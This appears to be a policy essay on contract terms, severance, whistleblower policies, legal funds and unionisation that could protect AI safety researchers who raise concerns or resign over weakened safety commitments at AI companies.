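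A judge dismissed the class action in July 2024, finding that the federal law on employee benefit plans didn't cover the payments. The staff appealed, and in August 2025 the two sides announced a settlement in principle. Many other staff had to pursue their claims separately in private arbitration.

Twitter's executives had the kind of double trigger that a safety researcher might want, but they weren't paid promptly and had to fight the new owner's finding of cause without the money. A former chief executive can keep up that fight for three years more easily than a researcher whose visa expires after 60 days. A stronger term would limit cause after a takeover to, say, fraud or a serious crime, and require the company to deposit the disputed money with a third party until an arbitrator decides.

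### Windsurf in 2025

Windsurf, a start-up that made AI tools for programmers, had been negotiating a sale to OpenAI for about $3 billion. The talks failed, and on 11 July 2025 Google announced that it was hiring Windsurf's chief executive, a co-founder and some of its researchers. Google agreed to pay about $2.4 billion for the hires and a non-exclusive licence to Windsurf's technology, but didn't buy any of the company.

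Around 40 people went to Google, and about 250 stayed at a company that had lost its leaders and its expected buyer. Many of those who stayed feared they would get nothing, especially recent hires who hadn't reached their vesting cliffs.

Even a single trigger would probably not have protected them. The shareholders still owned the company, and the company still owned its technology and could license it to others. Most definitions of a change of control require a transfer of shares or assets, but in this deal the value moved with the people. Microsoft, Amazon and Google had each made a similar deal with an AI start-up in 2024, so a researcher joining a small AI company now has good reason to ask about such deals. A better definition would include any deal in which one buyer licenses the company's main technology and hires its founders or a set share of its technical staff.

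Another AI company, Cognition, agreed to buy the rest of Windsurf three days later. It said every employee would share in the proceeds, and it would waive the cliffs and speed up vesting for work already done. These benefits were the new owner's choice. About three weeks later, Cognition had dismissed about 30 of the employees and was offering the others nine months' pay to leave. For the invented researcher, nine months' salary would be $225,000.

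### Could abandoning a safety commitment be a good reason to resign?

Parties to a contract can define good reason almost any way they like, so a company could promise severance to researchers who resign because it dropped a safety commitment. The usual definitions sometimes cover similar resignations. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, notes that the filing shows who can pause a release, and urges investors to test whether that authority would survive a missed revenue target. If the company took that authority away, the person who held it might have good reason to resign under the usual definitions, but colleagues who had relied on it would not.

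A clause for the rest of the safety staff has to be precise, because companies change their commitments. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023), Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safety measures, ASL-4, by the time a model reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under the third level. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* argued that the company had only partly kept the promise, because it had published capability thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed warning signs it had also promised. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked.

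Both sides could cite a real document, so if a contract had let staff resign when "the company breaks its safety policy", an arbitrator would first have had to decide which policy it meant. The researcher would probably have got nothing under a clause tied to the current policy, but would have had a good case under one tied to the 2023 text.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped its pledge to pause development if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research. One executive said such promises made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Dropping the pledge did not breach the new policy, which no longer contained it. A useful clause therefore has to apply when a company weakens its policy as well as when it breaches it.

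It might read: "The employee has good reason to resign if the company releases a model without completing the tests in Annex A, or removes or weakens a commitment in Annex B." The annexes would be dated copies that the company couldn't change without the employee's agreement. The remaining terms should settle the points that the two sides would otherwise argue about:

- Commitments describe events that someone can check, such as a finished test or a named official's written approval. "The company will act responsibly" would be useless.
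- An independent body, such as an outside evaluator, can approve a change in advance as no less safe. Otherwise the company couldn't replace an outdated test without giving people a right to severance.
- The 90 days for giving notice start when the employee learns of the breach, since a company may not announce that it skipped a test.
- The company must give the arbitrator its test records and release approvals in confidence. If it can't produce them, the arbitrator assumes that the test didn't happen.
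- The company can fix the problem within 30 days by withdrawing the model or restoring the commitment. It can't do this once it has published a model for anyone to download.

The third and fourth terms matter most for proof. Researchers lose access to the company's systems when they leave, and copying the records beforehand could be cause for dismissal. With these terms, they would only need to know which test was missing and roughly when.

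The clause wouldn't cover general alarm. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026) cites an Axios report of widespread concern among staff at Anthropic and OpenAI that it may not be safe to release their internal models or keep training more capable ones. An employee who shares that concern would still need a listed event to be paid. This limit matters, since Jacob Coxon accused Anthropic of no particular breach, but without the limit the company would be promising to pay anyone who became worried.

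One objection is that the clause would pay safety staff to leave just when the company most needed them. If 50 researchers, each paid the same as the invented researcher, had resigned over the February change on Rao's ordinary terms, Anthropic would have owed them $65 million and lost much of its safety expertise. The contract could reduce this risk by giving staff a year after the notice to resign and still collect the money, so that they could stay and argue for a reversal in the meantime.

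A harder problem is that a company can avoid the clause by promising less. If every commitment in Annex B could cost it tens of millions of dollars, its lawyers would want a short, vague annex. The clause would therefore work best for a few commitments that the company has already made in public or that the law requires, because the company would find it awkward to explain their absence from the contract to researchers it was trying to hire.

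## What could companies and outside bodies guarantee in advance?

A good-reason clause pays people who resign over a broken commitment, but it doesn't help those who are dismissed or who want to stay and argue. Other guarantees could help them, but staff have to get these before a dispute begins. A company gives up very little by promising a new researcher written reasons for any dismissal. If it later suspects that researcher of leaking, its lawyers will probably advise against putting anything in writing.

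| Guarantee | Who pays | What triggers it | What it relieves | How people could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severance with no non-disparagement clause | Company | Dismissal without cause | Loss of income | Company invents a cause; employee stops working and waits for dismissal |
| Continued vesting for six months | Company | Dismissal without cause | Part of the loss of unvested equity | Company threatens to stop the vesting if the person criticises it |
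| Money held by a third party | Company makes the deposit; the loser pays the fees | A dispute over cause | Pressure to settle cheaply | Either side drags out the case |
| Approval by independent directors | Company, mostly in directors' time | A plan to dismiss or demote senior safety staff | Fear of dismissal for unwelcome findings | Executives show the directors a one-sided file |
| Written reasons and an appeal | Company, in staff time | Any dismissal for misconduct | Fear of an accusation nobody can answer | Company writes vague reasons; employee publishes selected parts |
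| Written rules on outside evaluators | Company | A conversation with an approved evaluator | Fear of breaking an unwritten rule | Company declares embarrassing subjects secret; employee passes on real secrets |
| Outside fund for legal and living costs | Donors | The fund accepts the case | Legal fees and some lost income | Donors support only the cases that suit them |

### Severance and continued vesting

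A company could promise every safety researcher six months' salary if it dismisses them without cause. The invented researcher would receive $150,000, twice the offer in the earlier examples. More importantly, the researcher would know about the money before deciding whether to raise a concern, as the workers did in the studies of unemployment benefits.

The company may still want a release of claims. It could pay half the severance unconditionally and the other half in return for the release, with no non-disparagement clause attached to either half. The confidentiality agreement signed at the start of the job would still protect its secrets.

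Continued vesting is worth more. If the researcher's grant kept vesting for six months after a dismissal at month 18, it would pay out another $500,000, a fifth of the $2.5 million at stake. But the shares would arrive month by month, so the company could threaten to withhold them from a former employee who gave a critical interview. That would bring back OpenAI's old exit terms on a smaller scale. Vesting all six months' worth on the researcher's last day of employment would be safer.

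The contract also has to address the vesting cliff. If vesting continued for six months after dismissal, someone dismissed at month 4 would pass a six-month cliff after leaving and end up with ten months' worth of shares ($833,333) for four months of work. A company that found this too generous could grant shares only for the months worked plus a shorter extension.

### Would guaranteed pay reward misconduct?

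Few companies would sign a contract that required them to pay $650,000 in severance and shares to a researcher who had sold a model's design to a competitor. Companies usually avoid this by excluding dismissal for cause, but then the company keeps the money whenever it alleges misconduct, and the employee has to fight for it without an income.

Holding the money with a third party avoids both problems. Within a week of the dismissal, the company would pay the researcher $75,000 that the contract bars it from reclaiming, and deposit the other $575,000 with a bank or law firm. An arbitrator would then have 90 days to decide whether there was cause for the dismissal. A private company could deposit the shares themselves, so nobody would have to agree on their value first.

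| Why the person left | Paid at once | What happens to the other $575,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy or poor work | $650,000 | Nothing left to decide |
| Alleged leak that the company can't prove | $75,000 | Goes to the researcher |
| Proven sale of trade secrets | $75,000 | Goes back to the company |
| Use of an unapproved messaging app | $75,000 | Depends on how the contract defines cause |
| Resignation with no good-reason clause | $0 | The company never owed it |

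In the worst case, the company pays a thief $75,000, and it can still sue for the damage. Leaving the deposit untouched for 90 days at 5% interest costs the company about $7,100 if it is right about the misconduct. The company no longer gains by delaying when its accusation is wrong.

The messaging-app row shows why the definition of cause matters. A contract could limit cause to serious and deliberate acts, such as theft, fraud or knowingly giving secrets to someone with no right to them. The company could still dismiss people for lesser breaches, but it would have to pay them.

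Guaranteed pay could also encourage departures. The payments don't go to people who resign, but a researcher who wants to leave could work badly until the company dismissed them. They would then receive six months' pay, $650,000, without working for it. Deducting what they earn in a new job from the payments would reduce this incentive. Someone who moved to a rival on equal terms would get nothing extra, while someone who went to a charity on $150,000 a year would still receive $575,000.

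Researchers can receive this kind of severance without having reported anything, which is an advantage over whistleblower law. Someone who expects a bad performance review has no reason to invent a safety concern to qualify.

### Who should approve a dismissal?

European Union banking law already protects a job similar to head of model evaluations. A bank can't remove its head of risk management unless the board, in its supervisory role, approves beforehand, which stops a chief executive from quickly dismissing the person whose job is to object.

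An AI company could give the same power to its independent directors. At OpenAI, these might be the members of the board's Safety and Security Committee, and at Anthropic, the directors whom the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects. The rule should cover demotions too, or a company could sideline an evaluator without dismissing them, by taking away their team.

OpenAI's managers can currently settle most cases among themselves. Under the company's policy on raising concerns, investigators discuss their findings with departments such as HR and then agree on any discipline with the appropriate manager. OpenAI may notify the board's audit committee if the allegations are serious enough, but the policy doesn't require the committee's consent.

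Directors get most of their information from executives, so their approval could become a formality. Letting the employee send the directors a written reply would help. The rule would also have missed the best-known recent cases, because Korbak, Balesni and Wang weren't heads of department. A board can't review every dismissal in a company of several thousand people, but it could review the dismissal of anyone who had made a formal safety report in the past year, whatever their rank.

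### What data protection officers show

European law also protects people whose job is to find their employer's faults. Many organisations must appoint a data protection officer to check how they handle personal information. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, an employer may not tell the officer how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise them for doing it. The officer reports directly to top management.

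German law goes further than the regulation and requires just cause for dismissing a data protection officer, even when the dismissal is unrelated to data protection. The German company Leistritz dismissed its officer in 2018, saying it was outsourcing the work. In the resulting case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that Germany could keep its stricter rule, as long as employers can still remove an officer who lacks the necessary skills or doesn't do the job properly.

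A year later, the court considered the case of an officer at the chip maker X-FAB Dresden who also chaired the works council, the body that represents staff. It held that an officer can't have other duties that involve deciding why and how the organisation uses personal data. Germany's Federal Labour Court then ruled that the two roles were incompatible, so the company could remove him as officer.

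An AI company could copy both parts of this arrangement by naming a few safety officers whom it may not dismiss for doing their job, and barring them from working on the products they assess. A researcher who both helps design a model and judges its safety would have to choose one role.

The protection would still leave room for argument about what the job includes. Talking to METR was part of Korbak's job, but OpenAI could still have argued that doing so on Signal wasn't. Except in countries with rules like Germany's, an officer also has to show that the employer acted because of the officer's work, the same problem whistleblowers face. A just-cause rule is more useful because the employer has to prove its reason.

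### Written reasons and an appeal

Minnesota's law shows that requiring written reasons for a dismissal is practical even where employment is at will. A dismissed worker there has 15 working days to ask for the reason, and the employer then has ten working days to give a truthful answer in writing. The worker can't sue for defamation over that answer, which removes one of the main incentives for employers to say nothing.

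Britain has a fuller procedure, set out in an official code of practice. An employer should tell the employee in writing what the alleged misconduct is, hold a meeting and allow an appeal. If the employer unreasonably ignores the code, a tribunal can raise the employee's compensation by up to 25%.

OpenAI's policy offers more to people who report misconduct than to people accused of it. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and usually gives an update within 30 days. It promises to treat the accused fairly, but the policy gives them no right to read or appeal the findings.

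A written reason for a leak investigation could itself contain secrets, so the company could put the sensitive details in an annex that only the employee, their lawyer and the person hearing the appeal may read. That person should have played no part in the investigation and ideally come from outside the company. The researcher should keep their salary until the appeal ends. A 30-day appeal would cost about $25,000 in salary for the invented researcher.

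### Rules for talking to outside evaluators

OpenAI's policy lists using non-approved communication channels as an example of misconduct. Staff may report concerns to outside authorities without telling the company, but the policy defines those authorities as government bodies. The nonprofit evaluator METR isn't one, so a researcher who contacts it depends on whatever permission a manager has given.

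When Anthropic gave METR staff employee-like access in autumn 2026, it told its own employees to share information with them, except in categories such as model architectures, according to Hindustan Times. Anthropic's employees can therefore assume that they may discuss a subject with METR staff unless it falls into an excluded category.

But the architecture exception covers what Balesni was trying to discuss, a design that makes a model's reasoning harder to read. Under a rule like Anthropic's, he would have known what he was allowed to say, but he might have had to leave out the details an evaluator would most need. A company could also allow discussion of those details with a few named evaluators in a secure room.

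Companies have good reason to be careful with outside reviewers. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) cites a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. It recommends precautions such as logging the files a reviewer opens and appointing one employee to coordinate the review.

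They also describe evidence that staff sometimes tell outside reviewers about problems they haven't told senior managers, and warn that staff may censor themselves. A coordinator who sits in on every interview would make this self-censorship worse. Instead, the coordinator could answer questions in writing, within a day, about what staff may share. The company would promise not to punish anyone who followed an answer, even if it turned out to be wrong.

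### What the companies have published

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit founded in Berlin, has asked AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. The Information reports that one unnamed company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter in response. By the end of January 2026, two of the five largest American developers had published something substantial.

| Company | Published policy | Who receives AI safety reports |
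|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Full policy, revised in January 2026 | Compliance team, which can pass them to senior leaders or a board committee |
| Anthropic | Only its policy on breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy | Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the report is about that officer |
| Google DeepMind | None | Not public |
| Meta | None | Not public |
| xAI | None | Not public |

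AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive of any leading AI company and judges that it at least partly meets eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations. But the policy gives people no way to appeal the outcome of their report, and it does not promise severance, continued vesting or board approval for dismissals.

Anthropic's published policy is narrower. It covers only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, so it doesn't apply when the company weakens that policy, as it did in February 2026. In December 2025, reports went to co-founder Jared Kaplan, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). He presumably has far more equity to lose from a delayed release than the person making the report. But Anthropic was the first leading AI company to commit publicly to monitoring how well its reporting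 system works, and outside reviewers could eventually check that.

xAI's reason for keeping its policy private was that it applies only to xAI employees, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 01* (2025). That isn't a good reason, because people deciding whether to become employees would like to read it too.

An unpublished whistleblowing policy isn't necessarily bad. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave overall scores of 4.9 to Google, 4.8 to OpenAI, 4.7 to Anthropic, 2.2 to Meta and 1.0 to xAI, with 10 the highest score on any item. The scores predate OpenAI's revision of its policy and Anthropic's publication of its own, and the institute relied partly on companies' own accounts.

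AIWI points out that promises in a company's internal policies usually give staff no enforceable rights, because American employment contracts let the company dismiss people at will. A researcher who wants guaranteed severance or a right to appeal therefore needs it in the contract itself.

Using an internal channel can also be risky. AIWI cites Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) figures showing that 75% of successful whistleblowers had first reported internally, but 95% of retaliation cases involved people who had done so. If both figures described the same group, internal reporters would be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation. The groups differ somewhat, so the true ratio is uncertain, but internal reporters are plausibly at greater risk because an employer can't easily punish someone for a report it doesn't know about. Half of the whistleblowers studied by Beri and Baker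 made their first report internally, so a guarantee that covered only reports to regulators would come too late for many people.

### Funds for legal fees and living costs

Three organisations offer money to AI whistleblowers, according to AIWI's *AI Whistleblower Defense Grants*. All three also give free legal advice, and people can approach them before deciding whether to report anything.

| Fund | Legal costs | Living costs | Where |
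|---|---|---|---|
| LASST | Yes | No | United States |
| Psst | Yes, with limits on paying outside lawyers | Yes | Worldwide |
| The Signals Network | Yes | Yes, but not long-term | Worldwide |

The listing dates from November 2025 and gives no totals for what the funds have paid to AI staff. Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Safety Whistleblower Legal Defense Fund* marked LASST's fund as inactive in April 2026, so LASST may no longer be making grants. Staff would need to check with LASST before counting on one.

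AIWI estimates that legal fees in retaliation cases commonly run from $20,000 to $200,000. A fund could realistically cover that, which would make a lawyer's letter much less threatening. The LASST fund doesn't require whistleblowers to prove financial need, according to AIWI's *LASST*, and this matters for people whose wealth is in shares they can't sell. But the fund prefers to pay after the whistleblower has incurred the expense, so someone without cash might still struggle.

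All three funds decide case by case, so none guarantees anything in advance. A fund could work more like insurance. It might promise up to $200,000 in legal fees and six months of modest living costs to any member who loses their job within a year of a good-faith report. Employees would join while still on good terms with the company. The fund would have to keep its membership list secret, since an employer might treat joining as a sign of disloyalty.

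Donors couldn't insure lost equity on the same scale. After Daniel Kokotajlo's dispute with OpenAI, someone suggested that donors replace half of what a whistleblower loses. That would be $1.25 million for the invented researcher, so a $10 million fund could help only eight people. Replacing equity could also cast much more doubt on their warnings than paying a lawyer does, because one reason to believe Jacob Coxon was that nobody had paid him to speak.

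### Should safety staff unionise?

Companies have little reason to offer most of these guarantees unless staff ask for them together. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* argues that AI researchers could do this more easily than most workers because they are hard to replace. If a dozen leading researchers threatened to walk out, the company would want to negotiate even if the law didn't require it to. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, likewise thinks companies fear losing staff who decide their employer is in the wrong.

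Employees have a federal right to act together over working conditions, even if there are only two of them and they have no recognised union. Protection from unfair dismissal is clearly a working condition, and the size of the safety team probably is too. The release of a dangerous model usually isn't, so a company could dismiss people who went on strike over that alone.

Astral Codex Ten doesn't expect AI staff to form an officially recognised union, because recognition takes a majority vote and would limit what the group could campaign for. But an informal group can't force the company to bargain. Recognised unions usually negotiate a just-cause clause, under which the employer must justify a dismissal to an independent arbitrator. Their members can also bring a union representative to an interview that might lead to discipline. A representative would have been useful to the OpenAI researchers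 when the security team asked them to unlock their phones.

The main objection is that unvested equity makes a threat to resign hard to believe. If 100 researchers like the one in the invented example resigned together, they would give up $250 million. The company knows this and may expect most of them to back down.

Acting together reduces each person's risk. A researcher who threatens to resign alone, with a 5% chance of changing the company's decision, has an expected loss of nearly $2.4 million if they are prepared to follow through. If 100 people make the same threat and have a 90% chance of success, the expected loss is $250,000 each. But this works only if the company believes they would leave. OpenAI's staff could credibly threaten to leave in November 2023 because Microsoft had offered to hire them and match their pay.

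Striking costs an employee much less than resigning. A month on strike would cost the hypothetical researcher $25,000 in salary, and the share plan might delay vesting by a month, but the researcher would not lose the $2.5 million. A 1938 Supreme Court decision allows the company to permanently replace people who strike for better terms, though it would find leading AI researchers difficult to replace. If they strike because the company violated labour law, the company has to give them their jobs back.

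Staff at Google DeepMind in London have already tried to organise, mainly over military contracts. Sofia Liguori, an engineer there, spent a year organising colleagues before she resigned in October 2026. She later said they should have gone on strike, according to HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*.

Equity also affects which demands union members would support. Most staff at an AI company don't work on safety, and a delayed release would cost them money by lowering the value of their shares. An engineer with $8.6 million in unvested equity might support written reasons for dismissal and a right to appeal, which cost shareholders almost nothing, but still vote against a strike to delay a model's release.
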